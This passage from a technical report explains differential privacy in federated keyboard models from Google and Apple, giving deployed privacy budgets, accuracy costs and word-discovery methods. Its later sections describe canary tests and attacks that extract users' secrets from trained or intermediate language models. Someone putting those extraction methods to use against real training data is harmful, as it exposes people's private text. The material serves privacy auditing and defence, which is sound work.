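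Researchers disagree about whether an ε near 10 counts as privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 10 lets the probability of an outcome change by up to a factor of 22,026, which they say is not a particularly strong guarantee, but they still recommend it as a reasonable target for machine learning. Their main argument is that the attacker in the definition is unrealistically well informed, because it knows every other person's data and needs only one yes-or-no answer, whereas a real attacker has to reconstruct whole sentences from very little. They also cite critics who say that guarantees much weaker than this are differential privacy in name only. Their argument about attackers applies less to one who can see every intermediate model, since audits that simulate such an attacker have come close to the proven limit.

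### Which unit the guarantee covers

So far, the unit that may be present or absent has been Ana's phone. The definition works equally well with other units, but the same ε can mean very different things depending on which one is used.

When the unit is a single training example, differential privacy hides whether one particular message was in the data. It protects Ana much less if she mentioned her illness in 20 messages. Ponomareva and colleagues give the general rule for groups, under which an ε of 2 for one example becomes 40 for 20 examples, and δ grows from 10⁻²⁴ to about 0.000005. For language models, the "example" is often just a run of tokens whose length an engineer chose for speed. At the same ε, protecting runs of 128 tokens is a stronger guarantee than protecting runs of 32.

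Federated learning makes it easy to protect a larger unit, because the phone combines all the text it trained on into one update, and the cap applies to that whole update. Gboard's guarantees cover a device, which for someone with one phone is the same as covering the person. If a family shares a tablet, the guarantee is stronger because it covers all of them together. If Ana types on a phone and a tablet and both take part, her guarantee is weaker. Bun and Steinke prove that ρ is multiplied by k² for a group of k, so with two devices her ρ of 0.89 could become 3.56, and her ε about 22.

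Other companies and tasks use smaller units. Ted translates Apple's limits for its keyboard and emoji statistics into a limit on one person's data for one day, which resets daily. In Google's 2024 search for new words, the unit was a single word, and each user could contribute up to 60 words in 60 days.

Even a device-level guarantee usually applies to only one training run. Xu and colleagues list a German next-word model with a ρ of 0.48 and a German model for ranking candidate words with a ρ of 0.89. A phone that took part in training both has a combined ρ of up to 1.37, which will rise as Google trains replacements. The reported values also exclude the privacy loss from choosing settings and from testing versions of the model on users to pick the best one.

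### Who adds the noise

In the procedure above, the server adds the noise after it has the sum, an arrangement called central differential privacy. The noise protects Ana from people who see the model afterwards, including users of other phones in the training run and anyone who extracts the weights from the app. It doesn't protect her from the server, which has the sum before adding the noise and, without secure aggregation, has her individual update too. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes Google carries out the procedure correctly.

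Under local differential privacy, each phone adds enough noise to protect its user's data before sending anything. The server never receives an update without noise, so the user need not trust it. However, the noise from all the phones accumulates when the updates are summed. Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each phone adds only a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation or protected hardware keeps the updates hidden until they have been summed.

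The table works this out for 6,500 phones when the guarantee calls for noise of 7 times the cap.

| Arrangement | Noise each phone adds | Noise in the total | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 7 | 564 | Everyone, including the server |
| Distributed | 0.09 | 7 | Anyone who sees only the total, including the server |
| Central | None | 7 | People who see the model, but not the server |

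Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of phones, so local noise here makes the total about 81 times noisier than it needs to be. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore prefer the distributed version wherever it is feasible.

The distributed version has the same weaknesses as the method that hides individual updates. A noise share of 0.09 gives Ana almost no protection by itself. A malicious server could fill her cohort with fake phones that add no noise, subtract their contributions, and recover her update with almost no noise on it. The total noise also falls when phones drop out, though losing a tenth of them reduces it by only about 5%.

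Google trained an American English and a Spanish model using secure aggregation with server noise, which is different from distributed differential privacy. The server never received a single phone's update, but it did receive the exact total for each round before adding noise. An operator could therefore still have tried the attacks on totals, while the full guarantee applied against a user who had the finished model. To protect people's data from an operator, the older Gboard systems relied on Google's internal rules and the size of the cohort.

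No matter who adds the noise, a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee through any later calculation that does not use the original data, including attempts to remove the noise. Converting the model into another format, fine-tuning it on public text or querying it any number of times therefore cannot raise ε.

### Secrets that several people type

Differential privacy hides what depends on one unit. It is not meant to hide what many people have in common, because the model is supposed to learn that. Its mathematics treats a popular phrase the same way as a secret that a group keeps.

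Suppose a family of four all type their home address, and all four phones take part in training. If any one of them had stayed out, the other three would still have taught the model the address. The guarantee for the four together has a ρ 16 times as large as the guarantee for one phone. With a ρ of 0.215 for each phone, an attacker whose guess at something all four typed has a one-in-a-million chance of being right could succeed up to 1 time in 60. For an office door code that ten colleagues have typed, the limit rises to 96%, so the guarantee offers little protection. These are worst cases, in which all the phones push the model in the same direction as hard as the cap allows. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

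Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that secrets shared by many people are normal in ordinary writing. Their examples include a company credit card that many employees use and the Panama Papers, which some 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing. They reject the idea that a fact becomes less private as more people know it, and doubt that it stops being private once any particular number of people know it.

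A user's messages may contain other people's secrets. In one of their examples, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Even if Alice switches off training, or the guarantee perfectly hides everything on her phone, Bob's messages still contain the news. In the Enron emails, they found an employee who had sent a colleague his wife's social security number. The wife had no account at the company, so she would have had no setting to change and no privacy unit of her own.

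Widening the unit to cover every conversation Alice takes part in, including the replies, would help only a little, since it would still miss what Bob writes to Charlie. The wider unit would also be hard to enforce in federated learning, because it would be spread over several phones that cap their updates separately. People would want a guarantee for each secret, however many people repeat it, but that would require somebody to know where each secret begins and ends.

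Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for the public, and perhaps then adapt them on each user's device. They accept that a model trained with differential privacy is better for users than the same model trained without it. Their approach doesn't suit keyboards well, because public text is a poor substitute for messages. The unknown token hides most door codes and card numbers, but it doesn't hide news like Alice's, which consists entirely of common words.

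## Privacy levels in deployed keyboard models and word counts

Google published its first formal privacy guarantee for a keyboard model in February 2022. It had capped the updates used to train a Spanish model and added noise to them since 2020, but without random sampling it could prove little about that model's privacy. According to McMahan and Thakurta, the replacement trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round and no phone taking part more than once in 24 hours. Its ρ was 0.81, equivalent to an ε of 8.9 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, and its quality was better than the 2020 model's.

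McMahan and Thakurta call Google's guarantee stronger than the ρ of 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for its 2020 census, but the two numbers are hard to compare. Google's ρ could be as high as 3.24 under the stricter definition that the Census Bureau uses. However, the 2.63 covers only the data for drawing electoral districts. With the five other releases that Ted lists from the same census, the total is about 55.

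### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

By 2023 every neural next-word model in Gboard had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for all future launches. Xu and colleagues describe 20 models, each trained with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. Their ρ values lie between 0.2 and 2, and two of the models also used secure aggregation. The table shows nine of the next-word models. Its last column compares each model with the one Google was already using, based on how often suggestions matched the next word people typed in live tests.

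| Language and country | Estimated population (millions) | Rounds | Most turns per phone | ρ | Previous model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | N-gram | +7.82% |
| English, Britain | 2.38 | 980 | 4 | 0.48 | N-gram | +7.72% |
| German, Germany | 3.24 | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | N-gram | +12.49% |
| Spanish, Argentina | 4.09 | 640 | 5 | 0.84 | Mixed | +3.50% |
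| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 2022 model, ρ 0.81 | +0.48% |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 | Neural, no guarantee | +0.40% |
| English, US | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | Neural, no guarantee | +0.11% |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | Neural, no guarantee | +0.15% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | Neural, no guarantee | +0.29% |

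The large gains in Europe come from replacing n-gram tables with neural networks, so they don't show how much privacy protection reduces performance. Comparisons with neural models that had no privacy guarantee are more useful. In those, American users picked the new model's suggestions only 0.39% less often, or 0.30% less often with secure aggregation.

Even these comparisons probably understate how much the noise harms the models. The new models started from public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training in one British test and may have hidden some of the harm. For a cleaner measurement in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained next-word models on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and varied only the amount of noise. With the best version of their method, accuracy was 24.87% at an ε of 8 and 23.13% at an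 ε of 2.

Google avoided most of this loss by using more phones. Doubling the phones in a round roughly doubles the shared signal in their combined updates, so the server can double the noise without hiding that signal. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, in more than three languages. The finished models were about equally accurate. Since ρ shrinks with the square of the multiplier, a phone's privacy loss in a single round was about 168 times smaller in the larger rounds.

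### Why smaller languages get weaker guarantees

In a small population, the server runs out of new phones sooner. Portugal has about 830,000 phones, enough for 128 rounds without reusing any, but in practice some phones took part again after only 54 rounds, and over 530 rounds a phone could take part eight times. Spain has five times as many phones, so its model could train for 1,900 rounds with each phone taking part at most three times.

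Population size only limits how strong the privacy guarantee can be, though, and Google's models often fell well short of that limit. The Argentine and Spanish populations are almost the same size, but the Argentine model has a ρ of 0.84 after a third as many rounds. Phones in Argentina rejoined training after as few as 90 rounds, against 526 in Spain, partly because Google set their timer to four days instead of six. For American English, too, a two-day timer let phones take part up to seven times, and ρ was 1.31. The version with secure aggregation used a six-day timer and half as many rounds, and its ρ was 0.25.

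In February 2024 Google Research announced the first keyboard models with an ε below 1. One was for Brazilian Portuguese and the other was a Spanish model trained across several Latin American countries. Both had an ε of 0.994 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The Brazilian run used a better scheme for making the noise cancel between rounds. It also needed more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, spread over 14 days, with at most two turns per phone. That is more than 24 million turns, so a country with fewer than 12 million phones could not repeat it. The Spanish model needed phones from several countries for the same reason.

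Better noise schemes do help smaller countries. In Spain, the new scheme alone lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42, with no more phones per round. Later in 2024, McMahan, Xu and Zhang tested a simpler one on models that rank candidate words as people type. The older schemes needed engineers to guess in advance how many rounds would pass between a phone's turns, and the guesses were poor. They expected 1,000 in Brazil and got more than 2,000. The new scheme tolerates such errors, and these are its results:

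| Country | Estimated population (millions) | Phones per round | Rounds | Most turns per phone | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.83 | 3,000 | 430 | 4 | 1.11 | 10.19 | 13.76% |
| Portugal | 0.83 | 6,000 | 320 | 6 | 0.75 | 8.19 | 13.66% |
| Spain | 4.21 | 6,500 | 1,280 | 4 | 0.16 | 3.46 | 13.98% |
| Indonesia | 8.9 | 6,500 | 2,350 | 5 | 0.20 | 3.93 | 5.87% |
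| Brazil | 16.6 | 6,500 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.022 | 1.25 | 13.86% |
| Brazil | 16.6 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 13.96% |

The two Brazilian rows show why adding phones to each round has diminishing returns. The larger rounds allowed nearly twice the noise, which alone would have cut ρ from 0.022 to about 0.0065. But phones took two turns instead of one, so ρ fell only to 0.014.

By the two-curve calculation from the last section, someone who starts at even odds when guessing whether a particular phone took part in training could be right at most 53% of the time with the Brazilian model in the last row, and 83% of the time with Portugal's 2023 next-word model. If they guess at something only that phone's owner typed, and the guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right without the model, the two models could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 440,000 and 1 in 420, respectively.

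Google staff calculated all of these values. The accounting code is public, so anyone can repeat the calculations, but the number of turns per phone comes from Google's measurements of its own training runs. The values leave out trial runs, which probably add little, because Xu and colleagues found that the same learning rate and cap worked across languages.

A bigger gap is that no published figure covers a phone's whole history with Gboard, which can include training several models. The 2022 and 2023 papers describe four models for Spanish in Spain, with ρ values of 0.81, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.89. A phone that took part in training as often as allowed for all four would have a total ρ of 2.57, or an ε of about 18. Few phones will have done so, and newer models add much less to the total.

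### Finding new words without reading them

Learning new words privately is harder for a keyboard company, because the result it shares internally is itself text. If a password that one person typed appears in the list of new words, adding noise to its count does not hide the password.

Google first considered having phones encode new words in small tables that secure aggregation can sum. The server would then decode the sum, add noise to the counts and drop rare words. This would hide who typed what, but Google Research notes that a curious server could still read every word in the sum before adding noise, even words only one person typed. Google wanted stronger protection for keyboards, so it built its 2024 system, which collects noised votes on the beginnings of words.

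The settings in Sun and colleagues show what one noisy vote reveals. To find common four-character beginnings of words, the server sends phones up to 10,000 common three-character ones. Each can continue with any of 100 letters, digits and symbols, which makes up to a million candidates. A phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" sends back a list of 46 candidates. The list has about a 50% chance of including "COVI", and the phone picks all the others at random.

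This gives a local ε of 10, which is a weak privacy guarantee. Most of the random entries will be nonsense such as "COV%", so someone reading a single list could often guess which entry was real. Sun and colleagues chose 10 after finding that the system discovered far fewer words when ε was much lower.

The protection improves greatly once the server adds up the votes. For each length of beginning, 500,000 phones each report on 60 words, using placeholders if they have fewer, which produces 30 million lists of 46 candidates. Each of the million candidates collects about 1,365 random votes, give or take 37, and one person's word adds at most one more. The server keeps only the 10,000 candidates with the most votes and moves on to the next character. By these figures, a beginning needs about 170 real contributions to have an even chance of being kept. Sun and colleagues calculate that a word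 contributed fewer than 45 times has at most a 5% chance of reaching the final list.

Sun and colleagues report a guarantee of ε = 0.315 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the final list. It covers one word, not one phone, so it is not directly comparable with the guarantees in the tables above, which look far weaker. A phone can contribute 60 words, and the general rule for groups turns 0.315 for one word into an ε of 18.9 for all 60, with a δ close to 1, which is no guarantee. The real protection is probably much better than this crude rule suggests, but they leave a guarantee for whole users to future work. The 0.315 also assumes that the server adds up the votes without inspecting individual ones.

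The American English run involved 15 million users and found words that account for 16.8% of typing outside Gboard's dictionary. They included "dragonborn", "afternoonish", "srry", "Soooooo" and Spanish words such as "quede". A similar run for Indonesian reached 17.5%. In earlier tests, the same method had recovered 77% to 92% of the usage of a set of rare words that Google already knew, so real new words are much harder to find. They are spread thinly over many spellings, and most never collect enough votes. The method does even worse for languages with few users.

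Google also added new words without using user data. It took a vetted word list from the Real Academia Española, which maintains the standard Spanish dictionary, and the list reduced the share of missing words in Spain by 7.3%.

Google has since moved from votes to encrypted uploads of whole words. Google Research explained in March 2025 that a program on the protected server hardware limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts the words, adds noise to the counts and releases only words whose noisy count is above a threshold. Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words this way in two days. The voting method had needed weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users.

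The threshold matters as much for privacy as the noise. Only words that somebody typed get a count, so a word's presence on the list would prove that somebody typed it, whatever its noisy count. In an example with invented settings, each phone may contribute one word, the noise follows the usual double-sided exponential curve for an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, and the threshold is 20. A word from a single phone has a true count of 1, so it would reach the list only if the noise added at least 19, which happens about four times in ten billion. In the real system phones can contribute several words, which requires wider noise and a higher threshold.

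Google states an ε of ln 3 per device per week for its 2025 system, so the final list can change an observer's odds about one phone by a factor of at most three. This guarantee covers all the words a phone contributes in a week, a much larger unit than the single word protected in 2024. However, it renews every week, and adding the weekly values over a year gives an ε of about 57.

Google now describes the older system's protection against snooping by the server as weak, with an ε of 10 "per device, per day". That figure understates the privacy loss because it spreads 60 words evenly over 60 days, while a phone votes on all 60 at once.

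### Apple's noised word reports

Apple has used local noise for word discovery since 2016. Its Sequence Fragment Puzzle method breaks words into pieces instead of growing them letter by letter. In Apple's example, "Despacito", the phone computes a small number from the whole word (97) and picks a fragment at random ("sp"). It then sends the fragment's position in the word and two noised reports, one for the whole word and one for "sp" together with 97. The server finds the most popular fragments at each position, joins those with the same number into candidate words, and checks the candidates against the reports on whole words. Without the number, it would join fragments of unrelated words.

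Each report is a row of 1,024 entries. A hash function, which maps any text to a fixed range, picks the one entry that the phone marks, and the phone then flips every entry at random with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(ε/2))

The phone reports the whole word with an ε of 2, flipping 27% of the entries. It reports the fragment with an ε of 6, flipping fewer than 5%, which leaves the true mark among nearly 50 false ones. Together the two reports have an ε of 8. The server also ignores anything whose count falls below a threshold.

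The words that Apple learned in English included "wyd", "bruh", "Mayweather" and "Despacito". The reports also revealed a fault in the keyboard. Many people appeared to be typing "lov" and "kno" because they accidentally hit the leftmost suggestion before finishing the word.

Apple's later overview instead gives an ε of 4 for each keyboard donation, with two donations a day, for a daily total of 8. Ted calculates a daily total of 16 from the fuller paper. The overview's formula for flipping also uses ε in place of ε/2, which would make the loss for a whole row twice the stated figure. This is probably a mistake, since the paper proves the version with ε/2.

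Outsiders worked out Apple's privacy settings before Apple had published any. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, decompiled Apple's program, watched it run and edited its configuration files to see what changed. Each record had an acceptably low ε of 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total ε of 16 a day across the four uses Apple had announced (emojis, new words, links into apps and search hints). One of the four did not work on Macs yet, so the actual limit there was 6. On iPhones it was 14.

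The allowance also renewed every day, with no lifetime limit. Unused allowance carried over, so somebody who used no emojis for 20 days and then typed many in ten languages could have a privacy loss of 10 on each of the next two days. Tang and colleagues found that a test version of the next iPhone software raised the daily limit by at least 29. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told Wired that 14 a day seemed "relatively pointless", according to 9to5Mac. The digital rights group Access Now noted that Apple's later paper did not refute the finding that the loss has no limit over time.

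Apple says it removes identifying information and breaks the link between records as they arrive. If so, nobody can tell that 30 reports came from one phone, and adding up their ε values overstates the privacy loss. This is a reasonable defence against someone who steals the database but a weaker one against Apple itself, so over a long period users still have to trust the server.

Here are the published values for word discovery side by side:

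| System | ε | Who worked it out | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, 2024, single votes | 10 | Google | One word, even if the server reads the votes | Up to 59 other words from the same phone |
| Gboard, 2024, final list | 0.315 | Google | One word, if the server sees only totals | The same |
| Gboard, 2025 | 1.1 | Google | One phone's words for a week | Other weeks; flaws in the hardware |
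| Apple new words, 2017 paper | 8 | Apple | The two reports on one word | Other words and days |
| Apple keyboard, later overview | 4 | Apple | One donation | The second daily donation; other days |
| Apple new words | 16 | Ted | One person's new words for a day | Other days; removal of identifiers |
| Apple, four uses, 2017 software | 16 | Tang and colleagues | One person's reports for a day | The same |

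### Learning from invented emails

Polling phones works for words and short phrases. Apple used this method in 2025 to learn what people request from Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emojis. Apple asks a random sample of phones whether a particular fragment has appeared on them, and some of the answers are random. Apple set the share of random answers so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

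Whole emails are too varied for this, so Apple uses a language model to write a large set of artificial emails on many topics, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?". Apple converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to some phones whose owners share analytics. Each phone compares them with a few of the owner's recent emails, picks the closest match and reports its choice with noise added. Apple learns which artificial emails phones chose most often, writes variations on those, perhaps replacing tennis with football, and can repeat the process.

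Having the phone choose among artificial emails limits what it can reveal, even before noise is added. Picking one of 1,000 emails conveys at most 10 bits, less than a third of the information in a phone number. The choice cannot reveal a surname or an address unless the language model happened to invent the same one. It can reveal a topic, since the closest match to a real email about a cancer diagnosis would be an artificial email about one, and there the user depends on the noise. Apple gives no ε for either the Genmoji polling or the emails, so outsiders cannot tell how strong that protection is.

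The method suits features such as email summaries, where Apple mainly needs realistic examples to train and test on. It would do less for a keyboard, because Apple's model writes the emails. The chosen emails show what people write about and in what style, but a keyboard can't learn words or phrases from them that the model couldn't already generate.

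## Tests of whether finished models repeat users' text

Someone with only the finished keyboard model can still search it for users' text, either in its suggestions or in the probabilities it gives to particular phrases. Researchers test what such a person could learn by planting invented phrases in the training data and looking for them in the finished model.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used the name canaries for phrases added to training data to test whether a model memorizes them. In one experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model to predict the next character. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole text. When they typed "My social security number is 078-", it supplied the remaining digits.

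Completion is a crude test, because a model can learn a phrase without ranking every next character first. Carlini and colleagues therefore also measure a phrase's exposure. They fill the blank in the phrase in every possible way, sort the results by the probability the model gives them, and find the canary's place in the list:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". The planted number ranked first in probability among the billion nine-digit numbers, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20. A number that nobody planted typically ranks halfway down the list and scores 1. The second most probable number, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. An attacker would need 500 million guesses on average to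 find the planted number without the model, but only one with it.

A casual user would still not have seen this number, because the model's top suggestion after "The random number is" was 0. High exposure means someone who works through the candidates will find the secret.

The highest possible score depends on the number of candidates. It is 30 for nine digits and 144 for eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the candidates are similar. Among 1,000 phrases that nobody planted, the best will score about 10 by chance, so *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) recommends comparing results with random guessing.

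Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in Gmail and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries, each up to 10,000 times, into training data of a billion word sequences. The highest exposure was about 10, too low for their methods to extract the canaries.

### Google's keyboard tests of 2020

Google researchers later ran two canary tests on a next-word model with 1.3 million weights, the kind used in Gboard. Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) describe one of them, a simulation, in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*. They divided Stack Overflow posts among about 392,000 simulated users and planted 90 canaries, each made of five random dictionary words, such as "qualifier winded alike configs txt". Between 4 and 103 users shared each canary.

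A canary counted as memorised if, after its first word, the model found the remaining four words more probable than any of 2 million random alternatives. A second test was whether a search for the most likely continuation produced the canary. The table shows the runs with the largest batches, which were 5,000 users per round in the federated runs.

| Whose text each user held | Training | Memorised, of 90 | Spelled out, of 90 | Accuracy |
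|---|---|---|---|---|
| No users; all text pooled and shuffled | Ordinary training on a server | 53 | 43 | 24.1% |
| Posts shuffled among users | Federated averaging | 65 | 58 | 24.6% |
| Posts shuffled among users | The same, with cap and noise (ε = 18.8) | 48 | 42 | 23.9% |
| Their own | Federated averaging | 26 | 2 | 24.5% |
| Their own | The same, with cap only | 11 | 0 | 24.0% |
| Their own | The same, with cap and noise (ε = 18.8) | 12 | 0 | 23.3% |
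| Their own | Cap only, a tenth of the training | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| Their own | Cap and noise, a tenth of the training (ε = 5.6) | 0 | 0 | 20.7% |

Federated averaging reduced memorisation only when each user held their own posts, probably because all the copies of a canary were then on a few phones and the model trained on them in fewer rounds. When the posts were shuffled, models trained with federated averaging memorised more canaries than models trained the ordinary way.

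Thakkar and colleagues attribute the lowest memorisation to differential privacy, but most of the reduction came from the cap. When users held their own posts, adding noise as well as the cap made almost no difference (12 canaries against 11). The zeros in the last two rows come from shorter training, which also made the model less accurate.

In the other test, described in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) trained Gboard's Spanish model on real phones for three weeks, with 20,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. Google could not prove this model's privacy. They added 189 simulated phones, each holding 200 sentences, and replaced some or all of those sentences with a canary. They ran the experiment only once, with the cap and the noise, so only the earlier simulation can show what difference these made.

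The table gives the ranks of the 27 canaries among 2 million random alternatives. The attacker knows a canary's first two words and is looking for the last three.

| Phones sharing the canary | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 |
| 4 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 1; 16; 762 | 263; 904; 4,900 |
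| 16 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 1; 1; 1 |

A search for likely continuations recovered seven of the canaries, six of which were shared by 16 phones. The test was much harsher than ordinary use because each simulated phone took part in about 1,150 rounds, 10 to 100 times as often as a real one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the canaries held by only one phone each were far from memorised. Nobody could have extracted them, but one of the nine ranked about 1,600th. If the model had learned nothing from those phones, the chance of any of the nine ranking that high would have been less than 1%, so the model probably did learn a little from a single phone. Canaries with 14 copies ranked better than those with 200, but this may be due to chance, since there was one run and only three canaries for each number of copies.

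Ranking first among 2 million alternatives also doesn't mean the canary is the most probable phrase overall. A dictionary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word endings, so hundreds of thousands of them could still be more probable than the canary. The test shows that an attacker who already suspects a phrase could confirm it. Without a phrase in mind, the attacker would have to rely on the search.

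### Large models trained by a few organisations

Models that organisations fine-tune together can be thousands of times larger than a keyboard model. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three simulated participants each trained on a different set of medical questions mixed with real clinical notes about 296 patients. The researchers repeated 30% of the notes ten times. Training lasted five rounds with one pass over the data in each, so each repeated note appeared 50 times in training.

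Researchers tested each model by prompting it with 10 to 500 tokens from a medical note and checking whether the next 50 tokens matched the original. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 0.06% of attempts produced an exact match. After full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, they found what they call alarmingly high rates of memorisation, especially for repeated notes and long prompts. Larger models generally memorised more. Results from the longest prompts overstate the danger from strangers, because few attackers would already have 500 tokens of somebody's medical record.

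LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. The benefit was much smaller for Mistral's 7-billion-weight model than for Llama 2 of the same size. LoRA gives no formal privacy guarantee, and some memorisation remained in every model.

A participant in federated training can extract personal details from other participants' data without using their words as prompts. In *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), the attacker is an organisation that follows the protocol and takes prompts from its own documents, which works because documents in the same field use similar phrases. It can also fine-tune the shared model on its own data to strengthen what the model has memorised. On Chinese legal texts, these methods recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that appeared only in other participants' data, with names, addresses and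 birthdays the most exposed. Some of these matches may be luck, since there are only about 30,000 plausible birthdays and an attacker can make many guesses.

*Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) also found memorisation across participants, though less than within a single participant's data. The amount of memorisation depended on the prompt length, how the model's output was chosen, and the federated algorithm.

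### Models saved between rounds

A participant in federated training receives many versions of the model, while a user of the finished product has only the last. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main differences from ordinary training. This access matters because a model partly forgets a participant's text in rounds where that participant is absent. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the exposure of planted secrets over 200 rounds and found that it rose sharply whenever the victim took part and fell afterward.

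The attacker is another participant who saves the model from each round and looks for the rounds in which a victim trained on secrets. Text such as card numbers mainly changes the feed-forward layers near the end of the model, while ordinary sentences change all layers about equally. The attacker therefore trains one comparison model on a collection of jokes and another on the same jokes plus 100 invented secrets, then checks which one each saved model resembles more. With one victim, the attack found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it picked were the victim's.

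The attacker then exaggerates the changes in those layers, much as Suliman and Leith exaggerated a single training step, and prompts the model with words that usually come before a secret, such as "Your verification code is". An attempt succeeds if one of the model's three most likely completions matches the secret exactly.

In the main experiment, 20 of 100 participants took part in each of 700 rounds, making five passes over their data. The researchers planted 200 invented secrets in Wikipedia text, repeating them up to 50 times. The attacker recovered 125 secrets from Google's Gemma, which has 2 billion weights, without interfering in training, and 137 by also sending tampered updates. When the server helped by sharing the victims' updates, the number rose to 142, or 71%. The figures for GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, were 111, 124 and 139. Even without exaggeration, the attacker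 recovered more secrets from saved models than from the final one.

Rashid and colleagues also tested defences, using 125 real secrets that they had found in the Enron emails.

| Defence | Secrets recovered, of 125 | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62 |
| Encryption that hides individual updates from the server | 64 | 67 |
| Removing identifiers before training | 41 | 55 |
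| Weakening the neurons that store private text | 38 | 68 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 46 | 75 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 29 | 88 |
| Removing identifiers and weakening neurons | 29 | 70 |

Encrypting the updates hardly helped, because this attacker needs only the shared model. Removing identifiers worked better than differential privacy at ε = 8 and left the model better at predicting text, although the removal software caught the sensitive parts of only 47% of the sequences.

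The attack suits training among a group of organisations much better than training a phone keyboard. A participant that joins a fifth of 700 rounds and makes five passes over its data each time trains on every secret about 700 times, even if the secret occurs only once. A phone takes part in far too few rounds for that.

### Speech recognisers

A canary for a speech recogniser is a recording with its transcript. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) planted recordings so fast that nobody could understand them, so a correct transcript had to come from memory. In a recogniser with 600 million weights, canaries that occurred only once had an average exposure of 4.8, which places a typical one in the top 4% of candidates. Unplanted recordings would average about 1.4. When the researchers capped the gradient on each processor during training, without adding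 noise, they detected no memorisation until a canary had occurred four times, and the model produced no transcripts for the fast recordings.

A speech recogniser can also be prompted to fill in missing words, as a keyboard model can. An attacker covers a name in a recording with noise, plays the recording to the model and checks which name it writes in the gap. The test measures memorisation only if the attacker compares the answers with those of a model that never trained on the recording, since the rest of the sentence may make a common name easy to guess.

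### What an audit adds to a proof

Canaries can also test a claim of differential privacy. Suppose researchers plant 1,000 canaries, keep another 1,000 out, and use an attack to guess which were planted. The attack picks out 200 of the planted canaries and wrongly picks 10 of the others. These invented figures are 20% and 1%. Leaving δ aside, the guarantee caps the ratio between these two rates at e^ε, so

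ε ≥ ln(20% / 1%) = 3.0

For example, a test might show, after allowing for chance, that ε is at least 3. If the developers had promised an ε of 2, then either the software is faulty or the promise does not cover what the researchers tested. If they had promised 9, the result would be consistent with the promise, but the true value could be anywhere between 3 and 9.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this kind of measurement should continue alongside proofs. A proof covers an algorithm under stated assumptions, while a canary passes through the whole system. If a programmer forgot to apply the cap, the proof would not change, but canaries might start to appear in the model's output.

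The differential privacy guarantee also limits exposure. At the ε of 8.9 that Google stated for its 2022 Spanish model, a random nine-digit number typed on one phone would have at most about a 1 in 136,000 chance of ranking first among all nine-digit numbers.

Measured leakage is usually far below what the proof allows. In the 2020 test on real phones, the noise was 0.8 times the cap, so each round added about 0.78 to a phone's ρ. Over 1,150 rounds, the simulated phones would have reached a ρ of about 900. The proof rules out nothing at that level, yet nobody could have extracted the canaries that only one phone held.

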